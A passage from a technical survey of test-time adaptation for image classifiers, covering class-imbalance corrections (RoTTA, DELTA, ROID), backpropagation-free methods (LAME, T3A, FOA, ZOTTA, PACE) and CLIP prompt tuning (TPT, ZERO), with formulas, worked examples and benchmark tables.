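Their own method, RoTTA, works with ordinary batch-normalized models. It normalizes all inputs with a slowly moving average of statistics from a memory of 64 images. The memory gives each predicted class an equal quota, which for 100 classes means at most one image per class. When an image has to make room, RoTTA removes the one with the highest score

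$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}}+\frac{H}{\ln C},$$

where $A$ is the number of test images since it arrived, $H$ is its prediction entropy and $C$ is the number of classes. A new image has a score of 0.5 plus its relative entropy. After 128 more images, the first term has risen to 0.88, so an old but certain image can lose its place to a new, moderately certain one.

RoTTA also replaces entropy minimization with a teacher and a student. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on strongly altered copies of the stored images, with less weight on older images. The teacher's parameters then move 0.1% of the way toward the student's. The table gives average errors on the sequence of 15 corruptions:

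| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| New statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA with batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| RoTTA without memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with entropy minimization | 78.2 | 95.0 |

In the last row, entropy minimization failed over a long stream despite a class-balanced memory and stable statistics. However, RoTTA's cautious adaptation reduces accuracy when the data are shuffled. In a later comparison on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, RoTTA's error was 67.3%, while Tent's was 62.6%.

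DELTA takes a simpler route and needs no stored images. It keeps moving averages $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$ of the test statistics and corrects the usual normalization with them:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_b}{\bar\sigma},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_b-\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the batch statistics. Multiplying out gives $\hat x=(x-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma$, so the output depends only on the moving averages. The correction affects the gradient, which treats $r$ and $d$ as constants but still passes through $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$. When Zhao and colleagues used moving averages directly with Tent, accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-100-C fell from 68.5% to 21.8%. Ioffe and Szegedy had described a similar failure in training. With the correction, accuracy on the shuffled data was 68.8%, and accuracy on a strongly correlated stream rose from 23.7% to 64.1%.

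A moving average helps only if it covers several classes. DELTA gives the previous average a weight of 0.95, so in the cat-and-dog example, 14 consecutive batches of cats move the mean from 0 to 0.51. For real video, Zhao and colleagues raised this weight to 0.999. On 49,006 video segments with 21 classes, accuracy was 74.0% without adaptation and 51.7% with Tent. Tent with DELTA reached 75.7%, a small gain over no adaptation.

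*pFedBBN* (2025) balances the statistics by keeping a separate mean for each predicted class and averaging these means with equal weight. In the batch with 90% cats, the class means are +1 and −1, so their average is 0, as on balanced data. But the method relies on pseudo-labels, so a dog that the model mistakes for a cat distorts the mean for cats.

### Class weights and prior correction

Even with better normalization statistics, gradient steps still favor common classes. DELTA's second component therefore divides each image's loss by a running estimate of its predicted class's frequency, and Nielen and colleagues later did the same. When the stream is correlated, this weighting helps much less than better normalization. Tent reached 22.5% accuracy on the correlated, long-tailed version of ImageNet-C with the stronger imbalance. Adding class weights raised this to 24.8%, correcting the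 normalization raised it to 39.6%, and doing both raised it to 41.9%.

*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) introduces ROID, which treats class frequencies differently in adaptation and in prediction. During adaptation, ROID gives more weight to images whose predictions are certain and differ from the recent average prediction. It ignores images whose predictions differ less than the average for the batch, so unlike EATA, it doesn't need a similarity threshold for each dataset. After each step, it moves the parameters 1% of the way back to their source values.

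These measures keep the model from favoring any class, which is a disadvantage if one class really does dominate the current batch. ROID therefore corrects the final predictions with Bayes' rule. If a model has learned class frequencies $q(y)$ and the true ones are $p(y)$, then the corrected prediction is proportional to

$$q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

ROID assumes that $q(y)$ is uniform and estimates $p(y)$ from the batch's average prediction $\hat p$. Since a single batch gives a rough estimate, it smooths the result:

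$$\bar p_c=\frac{\hat p_c+\gamma}{1+\gamma C},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\max(1/B,\,1/C)}{\max_c\hat p_c},$$

where $B$ is the batch size. For two classes with $\hat p=(0.9,\,0.1)$, $\gamma$ is 0.56 and the smoothed frequencies are 0.69 and 0.31. An image that the model finds equally likely to be a cat or a dog then gets a probability of 0.69 for "cat". If $\hat p$ is uniform, the correction changes nothing.

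Marsden and colleagues added the components one at a time. The table gives average errors over several datasets:

| Components | Shuffled | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| Self-training loss alone | 52.6 | 80.0 |
| With certainty and diversity weights | 46.1 | 60.4 |
| With return toward source parameters | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| With consistency across altered views | 43.9 | 45.7 |
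| With prior correction | 43.9 | 26.8 |

Prior correction reduced error by 18.9 points on sorted streams without changing the model, and did not increase it on shuffled ones. The benefit is largest on sorted streams, because each batch contains almost only one class, and it shrinks as the correlation weakens. ROID also doesn't correct batch statistics. On sorted ImageNet-C images, recomputing them raised ResNet-50's error by 13.8 points to 95.8%, so Marsden and colleagues tested sorted streams only on networks with group or layer normalization. On a correlated stream of mixed corruptions, a vision transformer's error was 60.2% without adaptation, 54.3% with SAR, 36.1% with LAME (which changes only the outputs), and 23.6% with ROID.

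The correction can also reinforce a mistake, because it estimates class frequencies from the model's own predictions. Under fog, Nielen and colleagues' unadapted model predicted "geyser" for close to 25% of images, although only 0.2% showed one. If the average prediction for a batch of 64 foggy images gave "geyser" a probability of 25% and spread the rest evenly over the other 999 classes, ROID would multiply the probability of "geyser" relative to each other class by about five.

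### The same predictions from two different causes

A model may predict "dog" for 90% of images because 90% of them show dogs (a true imbalance) or because it mistakes cats for dogs (prediction bias). Encouraging the model to predict all classes equally often helps with prediction bias but does harm if the imbalance is real.

Unequal class frequencies and correlated test streams both occur in practice. Even a balanced test set can produce very unbalanced predictions. Zhao and colleagues counted predictions on noisy CIFAR-100 images, with exactly 100 images per class. The most frequently predicted class received 956 more predictions than the least frequently predicted one, compared with a difference of 46 on clean images.

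Adding a penalty that pushes predictions toward equal class frequencies gave lower accuracy on ImageNet-C than DELTA's class weights. Accuracy was 48.9% with the penalty and 49.9% with the weights on shuffled, balanced data, 43.1% and 48.4% on long-tailed data, and 27.7% and 47.4% on correlated data. The weights do less harm because they don't force the model to predict all classes equally often.

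Predictions alone can't always reveal the cause of an imbalance. Suppose a model predicts "dog" when its score is positive, and it receives 100 images in one of two places. At a kennel, 90 of the animals are dogs and the camera works normally. At a clinic, 50 are dogs, and haze on the lens raises the scores of most of the cats and of the less typical dogs. Both places produce the same scores:

| Score | Images | True class at the kennel | True class at the clinic |
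|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | dog | dog |
| 1 | 40 | dog | cat |
| −1 | 10 | cat | cat |
| Accuracy without adaptation | | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy after subtracting 2 from every score | | 60% | 100% |

Subtracting 2 makes the model predict 50 dogs and 50 cats. This corrects 40 mistakes at the clinic and creates 40 at the kennel. A method that receives only the scores must treat the two places alike, since the entropies, confidences and predicted frequencies are identical at both. More images with the same distribution of scores wouldn't help it tell them apart.

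Several kinds of additional information would settle the matter:

- **Known frequencies:** The kennel's admission records would show that 90% of its animals are dogs.
- **A few labels:** In this example, the true class of a single image with a score of 1 is enough. In practice such a group would contain both classes, so one would need a random sample of labels. *WISE-ATTA* studies when to request labels on a limited budget, and *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025) asks only whether a prediction is right or wrong.
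- **Known examples under the new conditions:** Photographs of a few familiar cats through the clinic's lens would reveal that their scores have risen.

Another option is to assume that each class still looks as it did in the source data, and to estimate the new class frequencies from the model's predictions on unlabeled images and its error rates on labeled source images. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that such methods typically need a batch of target data and do not address frequencies that keep changing. At the clinic, the assumption is false because the haze has changed how cats look to the model, so the method would estimate 90% dogs in both places.

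### What balancing costs when the frequencies are unequal

*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measured the effect of assuming the wrong class frequencies, using a source model trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Dividing predictions by the source frequencies worked best when the target classes became balanced, because it removed the bias the model had learned. When the target kept the source imbalance, the same division suppressed classes that were still common, and assuming uniform frequencies worked better.

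The same choice arises for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) corrects a running estimate of the model's bias toward certain classes, but assumes the true class frequencies are nearly uniform. In a controlled comparison, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that existing methods stayed fairly stable on correlated streams but did not use the information in the streams' class frequencies. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) also reports stability as its main result. Its method, which keeps the classifier frozen, averaged 61.8% accuracy with highly skewed batches, slightly below its accuracy on shuffled data.

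The most direct test compares uniform class frequencies with the true ones within the same method. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) store the last 1,024 predictions. They alternate between rescaling each class's total to match a chosen target and rescaling each image's probabilities to sum to one. The model then learns partly from these balanced pseudo-labels.

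They built ImageNet-C streams in which 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, with a new set of common classes for every corruption. They tested a teacher-student method at three speeds of adaptation. In another test, they added balancing to EATA and showed it only 50 classes, the same ones throughout, over five passes. The table gives errors, for EATA in the fifth pass:

| Stream and setting | No balancing | Uniform target | True frequencies |
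|---|---|---|---|
| Changing common classes, fast | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| Changing common classes, medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Changing common classes, slow | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |
| Only 50 classes, EATA, lower learning rate | 44.2 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| Only 50 classes, EATA, higher learning rate | 76.9 | 52.9 | 37.3 |

At the fast speed, the method collapsed in two of three runs without balancing, while the uniform target prevented collapse even though it was far from the true frequencies. At the slow speed, where the model was already stable, the uniform target raised the error by 1.6 points. Balancing also made a faster speed usable. The lowest error with the uniform target was 42.9%, at medium speed, compared with 47.5% without balancing, at slow speed.

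The uniform target did more harm when 950 classes never appeared, because it kept assigning probability to them. At the lower learning rate, EATA's error fell from 51.2% in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth as the model specialized in the 50 classes present. With the uniform target, the error fell only from 51.6% to 48.7%. With the true frequencies, even the higher learning rate was safe in both runs, and the error fell from 54.6% to 37.3%. Amar and Lindenbaum took these frequencies from the test labels, which a deployed model would not have.

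## Adaptation without backpropagation

Apart from recomputing normalization statistics, most methods so far rely on backpropagation. Other methods avoid it by changing only the outputs, the final classifier or an extra input called a prompt. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses the same three categories. Some newer methods also adjust scale and shift parameters by trying small changes and running the network forward to see which help.

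These methods suit quantized models, which store numbers in fewer bits, such as eight or six instead of 32. Rounding gives the network's output a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation fails unless developers substitute an approximate gradient, as Cha and colleagues did for Tent. Quantized models also need adaptation more than full-precision ones. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear models that rounding to $n$ bits adds an error under distribution shift proportional to $1/2^{2n}$, so going from eight bits to six multiplies this error by 16. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a vision transformer's accuracy without adaptation on ImageNet-C at the highest severity was 55.5% with 32 bits, 54.1% with eight and 47.7% with six.

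Tent can require more memory than small devices have, which is another reason to avoid gradients. Some specialized chips have built-in weights that no method can change. In other cases, the model's owner keeps the parameters private. Liang and colleagues describe methods for this setting that adjust only the predictions.

### LAME: making similar images agree

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the network unchanged and correct its predictions one batch at a time. Their method, LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation), assumes that images with similar features probably belong to the same class. Let $q_i$ be the model's prediction for image $i$, $z_i$ the corrected prediction, and $w_{ij}$ the affinity between images $i$ and $j$, which is higher for more similar features. LAME minimizes

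$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^\top z_j.$$

The first term keeps each correction close to the original prediction. The second rewards similar images for having the same class. (The published formula omits the ½, which only rescales the affinities.)

Each image's best correction depends on all the others, so LAME solves the problem in rounds. It starts from $z_i=q_i$ and replaces the second term with its tangent at the current solution. This gives a separate update for each image $i$ and class $k$:

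$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\exp\bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\bigr)}{\sum_{c}q_{ic}\exp\bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jc}\bigr)}.$$

If the matrix of affinities is positive semi-definite, no round can increase the objective.

Take three video frames of the same cat, with an affinity of 1 between every pair and between each frame and itself. The model mistakes the cat for a dog in the third frame:

| Frame | Original probability of "cat" | After one round | After many rounds |
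|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The original probabilities add up to 2.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", so the first round multiplies each frame's odds of "cat" by $e^{2.1-0.9}\approx3.3$. In the third frame, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2.2, a probability of 0.69. If the third frame had no affinity with the other two, it would still favor "dog" after one round, with a probability of 0.65.

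Boudiaf and colleagues tuned each method on 12 validation scenarios and used the same settings on seven test scenarios. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME. With a second ResNet-50, trained slightly differently, Tent lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 28.5%, while LAME raised it to 57.7%. LAME took about half the time and memory of the methods that update weights.

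LAME helped most on correlated streams, which included two video datasets. It raised accuracy on these streams by 6.7 points on average. On shuffled, balanced streams, it lowered accuracy by up to about half a point. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from a thousand equally frequent classes, an image has a 6% chance of sharing its class with any other, so its nearest neighbors usually belong to different classes. Niu and colleagues found larger losses on shuffled ImageNet-C images, where LAME lowered the transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 54.1% on average and from 32.6% to 24.7% on low-contrast images. Low contrast probably makes the network represent images of different classes more similarly.

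### T3A: new templates for the classes

The last layer of a classifier usually compares an image's feature vector $z$ with one weight vector $\omega_k$ per class and picks the class with the largest product $z\cdot\omega_k$, ignoring any bias terms. The weight vectors act as templates, and templates learned from source data may fit the target data poorly. T3A (test-time template adjuster), by Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, replaces them with averages of test features. For each batch, it does the following:

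1. It predicts a class for each image with the original classifier.
2. It scales each feature vector to length one and adds it to the predicted class's support set. Each set starts with the original template, also scaled.
3. It keeps only the entries with the lowest prediction entropy in each set.
4. It averages each set to get a new template $c_k$ and predicts the class with the largest $z\cdot c_k$.

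Suppose the original templates are $(1,0)$ for cats and $(0,1)$ for dogs. A shift moves typical dogs to $(0.6,0.8)$, and a less typical dog at $(0.75,0.66)$ scores 0.75 for "cat" and 0.66 for "dog". If the dog set holds its original template and two typical dogs, and the cat set holds its original template and two cats at $(0.96,0.28)$, the averages are $(0.40,0.87)$ for dogs and $(0.97,0.19)$ for cats. The less typical dog now scores 0.85 for "cat" and 0.87 for "dog", so T3A corrects the mistake.

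Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on models trained on several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and applied to another, such as sketches. T3A raised ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over four benchmarks, and it helped all ten architectures tested. In *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022), T3A was the only one of four existing methods compared, including Tent, that improved accuracy on every dataset. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) estimates each class's feature distribution, not just its average, without gradients.

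On ImageNet-C, T3A raised the transformer's average accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.9%. On the six-bit version, it lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 45.4%.

### FOA: searching for a prompt

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. FOA (forward-optimization adaptation), by Niu and colleagues, adds three more vectors to this input. These vectors, called the prompt, contain 2,304 adjustable numbers. Every later layer can use the prompt, so it changes the image's features without changing any weights.

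FOA scores a prompt $p$ on a batch $X$ with

$$\sum_{x\in X}H(x)+\lambda\sum_{l}\Bigl(\lVert\mu_l(X)-\mu_l^{s}\rVert+\lVert\sigma_l(X)-\sigma_l^{s}\rVert\Bigr),$$

where lower is better. $H(x)$ is the prediction entropy, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features in layer $l$ that the model uses for classification. The superscript $s$ marks their values on source images. FOA therefore needs some source data, though 32 unlabeled images are enough.

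FOA searches for a good prompt using the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). For each batch, it draws $K$ candidate prompts from a normal distribution, runs the batch through the network with each one and ranks them by score. It then moves the distribution toward the best candidates and adjusts its spread. For the batch's predictions, it uses the network's output with the best-scoring prompt. FOA also shifts the final features by the difference between their average on source images and a running average on test images.

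With $K=28$, FOA reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 59.6% for Tent and 62.7% for SAR, and used 832 MB of memory, about a sixth as much as Tent. It took 3,386 seconds to process 50,000 images, while Tent took 259. With $K=2$, FOA matched Tent's accuracy in about the same time. FOA also raised the accuracy of the eight-bit model from 54.1% to 63.5% and that of the six-bit model from 47.7% to 55.8%.

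Shifting the final features alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, with almost no extra computation. The prompt search reached 65.4% without this shift. When Niu and colleagues also removed the entropy term from the score, accuracy was still 63.4%, so most of the benefit came from matching the source statistics.

FOA works less well on convolutional networks, where a change to the input affects only nearby positions in each layer. On images with Gaussian noise, a version for ResNet-50 reached 22.6% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for recomputed statistics and 29.4% for Tent.

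### Newer methods at equal compute

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, which contains little information when there are just two. ZOA (zeroth-order adaptation), by Deng and colleagues, also uses the size of the difference. It runs the batch once with the current parameters $\theta$ and once with a small random change $c\epsilon$, then estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+c\epsilon)-L(\theta)}{c}\,\epsilon.$$

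If $c=0.01$ and the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98, the estimated slope along $\epsilon$ is −2. If the loss falls to 1.90 instead, the slope is −10 and the update is five times as large, although a ranking of the losses would be the same in both cases.

In *ZOTTA*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that gradient estimates from a single random direction were almost unrelated to the true gradient when they covered all of a transformer's thousands of scale and shift parameters. Their method updates only three layers, chosen because the features of clean and corrupted images differ clearly there. It averages estimates from several random directions and uses a loss similar to FOA's.

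Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the transformer and batches of 64. Time is for 50,000 images on one graphics card:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Accuracy (%) | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 0 | 55.5 | 54 | 819 |
| LAME | 1 | 0 | 54.1 | 55 | 819 |
| T3A | 1 | 0 | 56.9 | 126 | 957 |
| ZOTTA | 2 | 0 | 61.7 | 114 | 824 |
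| FOA | 10 | 0 | 62.4 | 621 | 831 |
| ZOTTA | 10 | 0 | 66.6 | 559 | 825 |
| FOA | 28 | 0 | 66.3 | 1,648 | 832 |
| ZOTTA | 28 | 0 | 67.6 | 1,561 | 828 |
| Tent | 1 | 1 | 59.6 | 123 | 5,165 |
| EATA | 1 | 1 | 66.5 | 128 | 5,175 |
| EATA, less memory | 1 | 1 | 66.5 | 226 | 2,701 |
| DeYO | 2 | 1 | 68.2 | 180 | 5,351 |

ZOTTA beats FOA by 4.2 points when both use ten passes and by 1.3 when both use 28. The ten-pass margin may be too large, because FOA's result with ten passes is slightly below the 62.7% that Niu and colleagues had reported with six.

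Gradient-based adaptation still performs better at equal running time. EATA reached 66.5% in 128 seconds, and ZOTTA needed more than four times as long to match it. The low-memory version of EATA stores fewer intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed, but it still used more than three times as much memory as ZOTTA. On a device with 1 GB of memory, only the gradient-free methods in the table would fit at this batch size.

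ZOTTA also works on convolutional networks. It raised a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 31.3% to 44.9%, close to EATA's 47.1%.

Two more methods from 2026 outperform FOA. Wang and Wang (2026), in *FOZO*, estimate gradients for a prompt by making random changes to it. They start with large changes, shrink them as adaptation settles, and return to large ones when the loss jumps. Sójka, Cygert and Masana (2026), in *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, introduce PACE, which uses CMA-ES to search over 2,304 numbers. A fixed random projection turns these into changes to 24,576 scale and shift parameters. PACE also saves earlier solutions and reuses them when similar conditions return.

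Both studies adapted the transformer to one corruption after another without resets. The table gives accuracy at equal numbers of forward passes:

| Images per corruption | Forward passes | FOA | ZOA | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 58.1 | 58.6 | FOZO: 59.5 |
| 5,000 | 28 | 61.3 | 61.8 | FOZO: 62.7 |
| 50,000 | 28 | 65.0 | 66.3 | PACE: 67.2 |

ZOTTA, FOZO and PACE each beat FOA by one to two points with 28 passes. It is unclear which of the three is best, because they were not compared with one another and their test streams differed. On quantized models, PACE had a smaller lead over ZOA, at 65.0% to 64.7% with eight bits and 58.1% to 57.5% with six.

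PACE can also save computation by pausing adaptation. By default, it stops when its search distribution has nearly stopped moving and starts again when the statistics of the first layer change. With these pauses, it adapted on only half of the batches, which cut the running time from 10.3 to 5.4 hours and lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 67.0%. On a Jetson Xavier NX, PACE processed 13 images per second once it had stopped adapting, compared with 0.45 for FOA, which never stops.

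### What fixed features cost

LAME and T3A can't separate two images that have identical final features, even if their features differ in earlier layers. How much this matters depends on the shift. Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained parts of a network with labels from the target data to see how much each part could contribute. On VLCS, a collection of four photographic datasets, retraining only the classifier raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 84.7%. This suggests that the original features were nearly good enough on VLCS and that T3A was limited by its lack of labels.

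Corruptions damage the features themselves, so methods that can change them do much better on ImageNet-C. FOA, ZOTTA and PACE all change features without backpropagation. Niu and colleagues tested what FOA gives up by adapting a prompt instead of the network, using the same loss and no shift of the final features:

| What changes | With gradients | With CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 64.6 | 65.4 |
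| Scale and shift parameters | 70.5 | 0.1 |

For adapting the prompt, CMA-ES was slightly more accurate than gradients. Using gradients to adapt the scale and shift parameters instead reached 70.5%, more than any method in the table of running times, so the choice to adapt the prompt was what limited accuracy. FOA's advantage over Tent therefore comes largely from its loss, which Tent could also use if source statistics were available. CMA-ES failed on the scale and shift parameters because there were too many of them. PACE avoids this problem by searching a smaller space.

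### Collapse without gradients

Minimizing entropy can lower accuracy whether it is done by search or by gradient descent. When Niu and colleagues scored prompts by entropy alone, accuracy fell to 44.9%, below the 55.5% without adaptation. Applying the same search to the scale and shift parameters gave an accuracy of 0.1%, while the model's confidence was 99 percentage points higher.

Matching source statistics helps steer the search away from solutions that give every image the same features, because the standard deviation of those features would be zero, far from its value on varied source images. The same term can mislead the search when a batch contains only one class, because its features should then vary less. FOA's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.1% when images arrived sorted by class, though it was still higher than Tent's 60.2%.

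T3A can accumulate errors without changing any weights inside the network, because its support sets carry over from batch to batch. When Niu and colleagues tested each corruption separately, T3A raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 38.3%. When Wang and Wang tested the corruptions in sequence without resetting T3A, it lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.1% to 12.1%. The support sets probably still held confident features from earlier corruptions, which did not match the new images.

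LAME starts afresh with each batch, so its mistakes can't build up across batches. It can still assign a batch of several classes to one class if the features look alike. FOA carries its prompt from one batch to the next, but removing the prompt restores the source model exactly.

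## Test-time prompt tuning of vision-language models

FOA adds its prompt to the image patches that enter a vision transformer. A model that also takes text can be adapted through a text prompt, the words that describe each class. Changing these words changes the classifier but not the weights or the image features. Most work on this idea uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions.

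### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding. CLIP is trained on batches of image-caption pairs with a contrastive loss, which increases the similarity between each image and its own caption and decreases the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch.

To get a classifier, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and computes its text embedding $t_c$. For an image with embedding $v$, the probability of class $c$ is

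$$p_c=\frac{e^{\cos(v,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the softmax temperature. If an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22 to the descriptions of a dog, a wolf and a cat, and $\tau$ is 0.01, the logits are 28, 26 and 22. The probabilities are then 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. This is zero-shot classification, since it needs no labeled examples of the classes.

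The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. The text encoder first looks up a vector for each word. In a learnable prompt, the vectors for "a photo of a" are free parameters, which gradient descent can move to values that match no real words, while the class name stays fixed. An earlier method, CoOp, learns such a prompt from 16 labeled images per class.

Batch statistics matter less here than in earlier sections because most of the experiments below use CLIP's transformer image encoders rather than its ResNet ones. The transformers use layer normalization, which stores no statistics.

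### TPT: one image, 64 views

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, introduced TPT, which minimizes marginal entropy as MEMO does but adjusts only the prompt. For each test image, TPT does the following:

1. It makes 63 random crops, resizes them and adds the original image, for a total of 64 views.
2. It computes a prediction for each view with the prompt "a photo of a".
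3. It keeps the tenth of the views with the lowest prediction entropy, which is six views.
4. It averages their predictions and computes the entropy of the average.
5. It takes one gradient step on this entropy, changing only the four prompt vectors.
6. It classifies the original image with the new prompt, then restores the old one.

Step 3 includes a filter because a random crop may miss the object. CLIP with a ResNet-50 averaged 40.7% accuracy on four variants of ImageNet without adaptation, 42.3% with TPT but no filter, and 43.9% with the filter, so the filter accounts for half the gain. Shu and colleagues also compared adapting the prompt, the text encoder, the image encoder and the whole model, all without the filter. Adapting the prompt gave the largest improvement and adapting the image encoder the smallest.

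The reset in step 6 is essential. When *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* left it out, TPT did well on the first 500 images, but its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

The next table gives accuracy with ViT-B/16, a common transformer version of CLIP. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and the last column averages ten datasets of more specialized classes, including flowers, pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images.

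| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt | 66.7 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 63.6 |
| CLIP, 80 handwritten prompts | 68.3 | 49.9 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 49.7 | 64.2 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 63.9 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| TPT, starting from CoOp | 73.6 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 77.3 | 49.3 | not reported |

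TPT gained an average of 3.6 points across the four ImageNet variants, with nearly half of that coming from ImageNet-A. Combining 80 handwritten prompts gained 2.2 points and required no tuning at test time. On the ten specialized datasets, TPT gained an average of 1.5 points and the handwritten prompts 1.0, but on satellite images the handwritten prompts reached 50.4% accuracy and TPT only 42.4%.

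TPT takes a lot of time and memory because the gradient has to pass through the text encoder for every class. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, it used 17.7 GB of memory on a desktop graphics card and took 0.57 seconds per image, or almost eight hours for 50,000 images. DiffTPT, a variant that creates some of its views with an image generator, took 21 seconds per image in the 2026 comparison.

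### ZERO: voting instead of a gradient step

*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gradient step is mostly unnecessary. Minimizing the entropy of the averaged prediction tends to strengthen whichever class already has the highest probability. If that class is the better answer, the model can predict it without taking the step.

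They state this as a proposition about the leading class $\hat c$ of the averaged prediction. If the update lowers the entropy of the average to zero, and $\hat c$ loses less probability than it had at the start, then $\hat c$ still leads afterward. This is because $\hat c$ keeps some probability, and at zero entropy only one class has any.

These conditions are demanding. TPT takes one step, which usually leaves the entropy well above zero. The condition on $\hat c$ also nearly assumes the conclusion, because at zero entropy only the predicted class has nonzero probability. The proof also relies on a linear approximation that holds only for small updates.

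Farina and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by counting how often the top class of the average prediction stayed the same after TPT's update. It stayed the same for 95.7% of the images in ImageNet, 95.6% in ImageNet-A, 94.9% in ImageNet-V2, 96.8% in ImageNet-R and 91.2% in ImageNet-Sketch. Even among the 10% of ImageNet images with the most uncertain averages, it stayed the same more than 82% of the time.

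The other half of the argument is that an average over views is more accurate than a single prediction. If five independent predictions between two classes are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time. But views of one photograph are not independent. A dog that looks like a wolf in the whole picture will probably look like one in most crops. When Farina and colleagues checked that averaging lowers the error, they averaged over different images of the same class, which is an easier case than crops of one image.

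Farina and colleagues' method, ZERO, makes the same 64 views as TPT and keeps the most confident 30%. Each remaining view then counts as one vote for its top class, regardless of confidence, because cropping makes CLIP overconfident. Voting this way is equivalent to averaging the predictions after lowering the softmax temperature to zero, hence the name.

| Method | ImageNet and four variants | ImageNet-A | Ten datasets | Satellite images | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
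|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt | 59.1 | 47.9 | 63.6 | 42.0 | not reported | not reported |
| TPT | 62.4 | 54.8 | 64.8 | 42.9 | 0.57 | 17.7 |
| ZERO | 63.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 34.3 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| ZERO, seven handwritten prompts | 66.1 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 42.2 | not reported | not reported |

ZERO is more accurate than TPT on the ImageNet sets with about a tenth of the computation, but slightly less accurate on the specialized datasets. It fails most clearly on satellite images. Crops of these images look much alike, and CLIP makes more errors on the crops than on the full images, so voting across crops provides little useful information.

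ZERO predicts the class that the views favor, whereas TPT classifies the original image. One gradient step may not move TPT's prediction all the way to the class that the views favor, which would help explain ZERO's advantage. If so, more steps should bring TPT closer to ZERO. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, increasing the number of steps from one to twenty raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, apparently on ImageNet-A, but took 15 times as long. ZERO scored 56.1% on ImageNet-A in the same benchmark.

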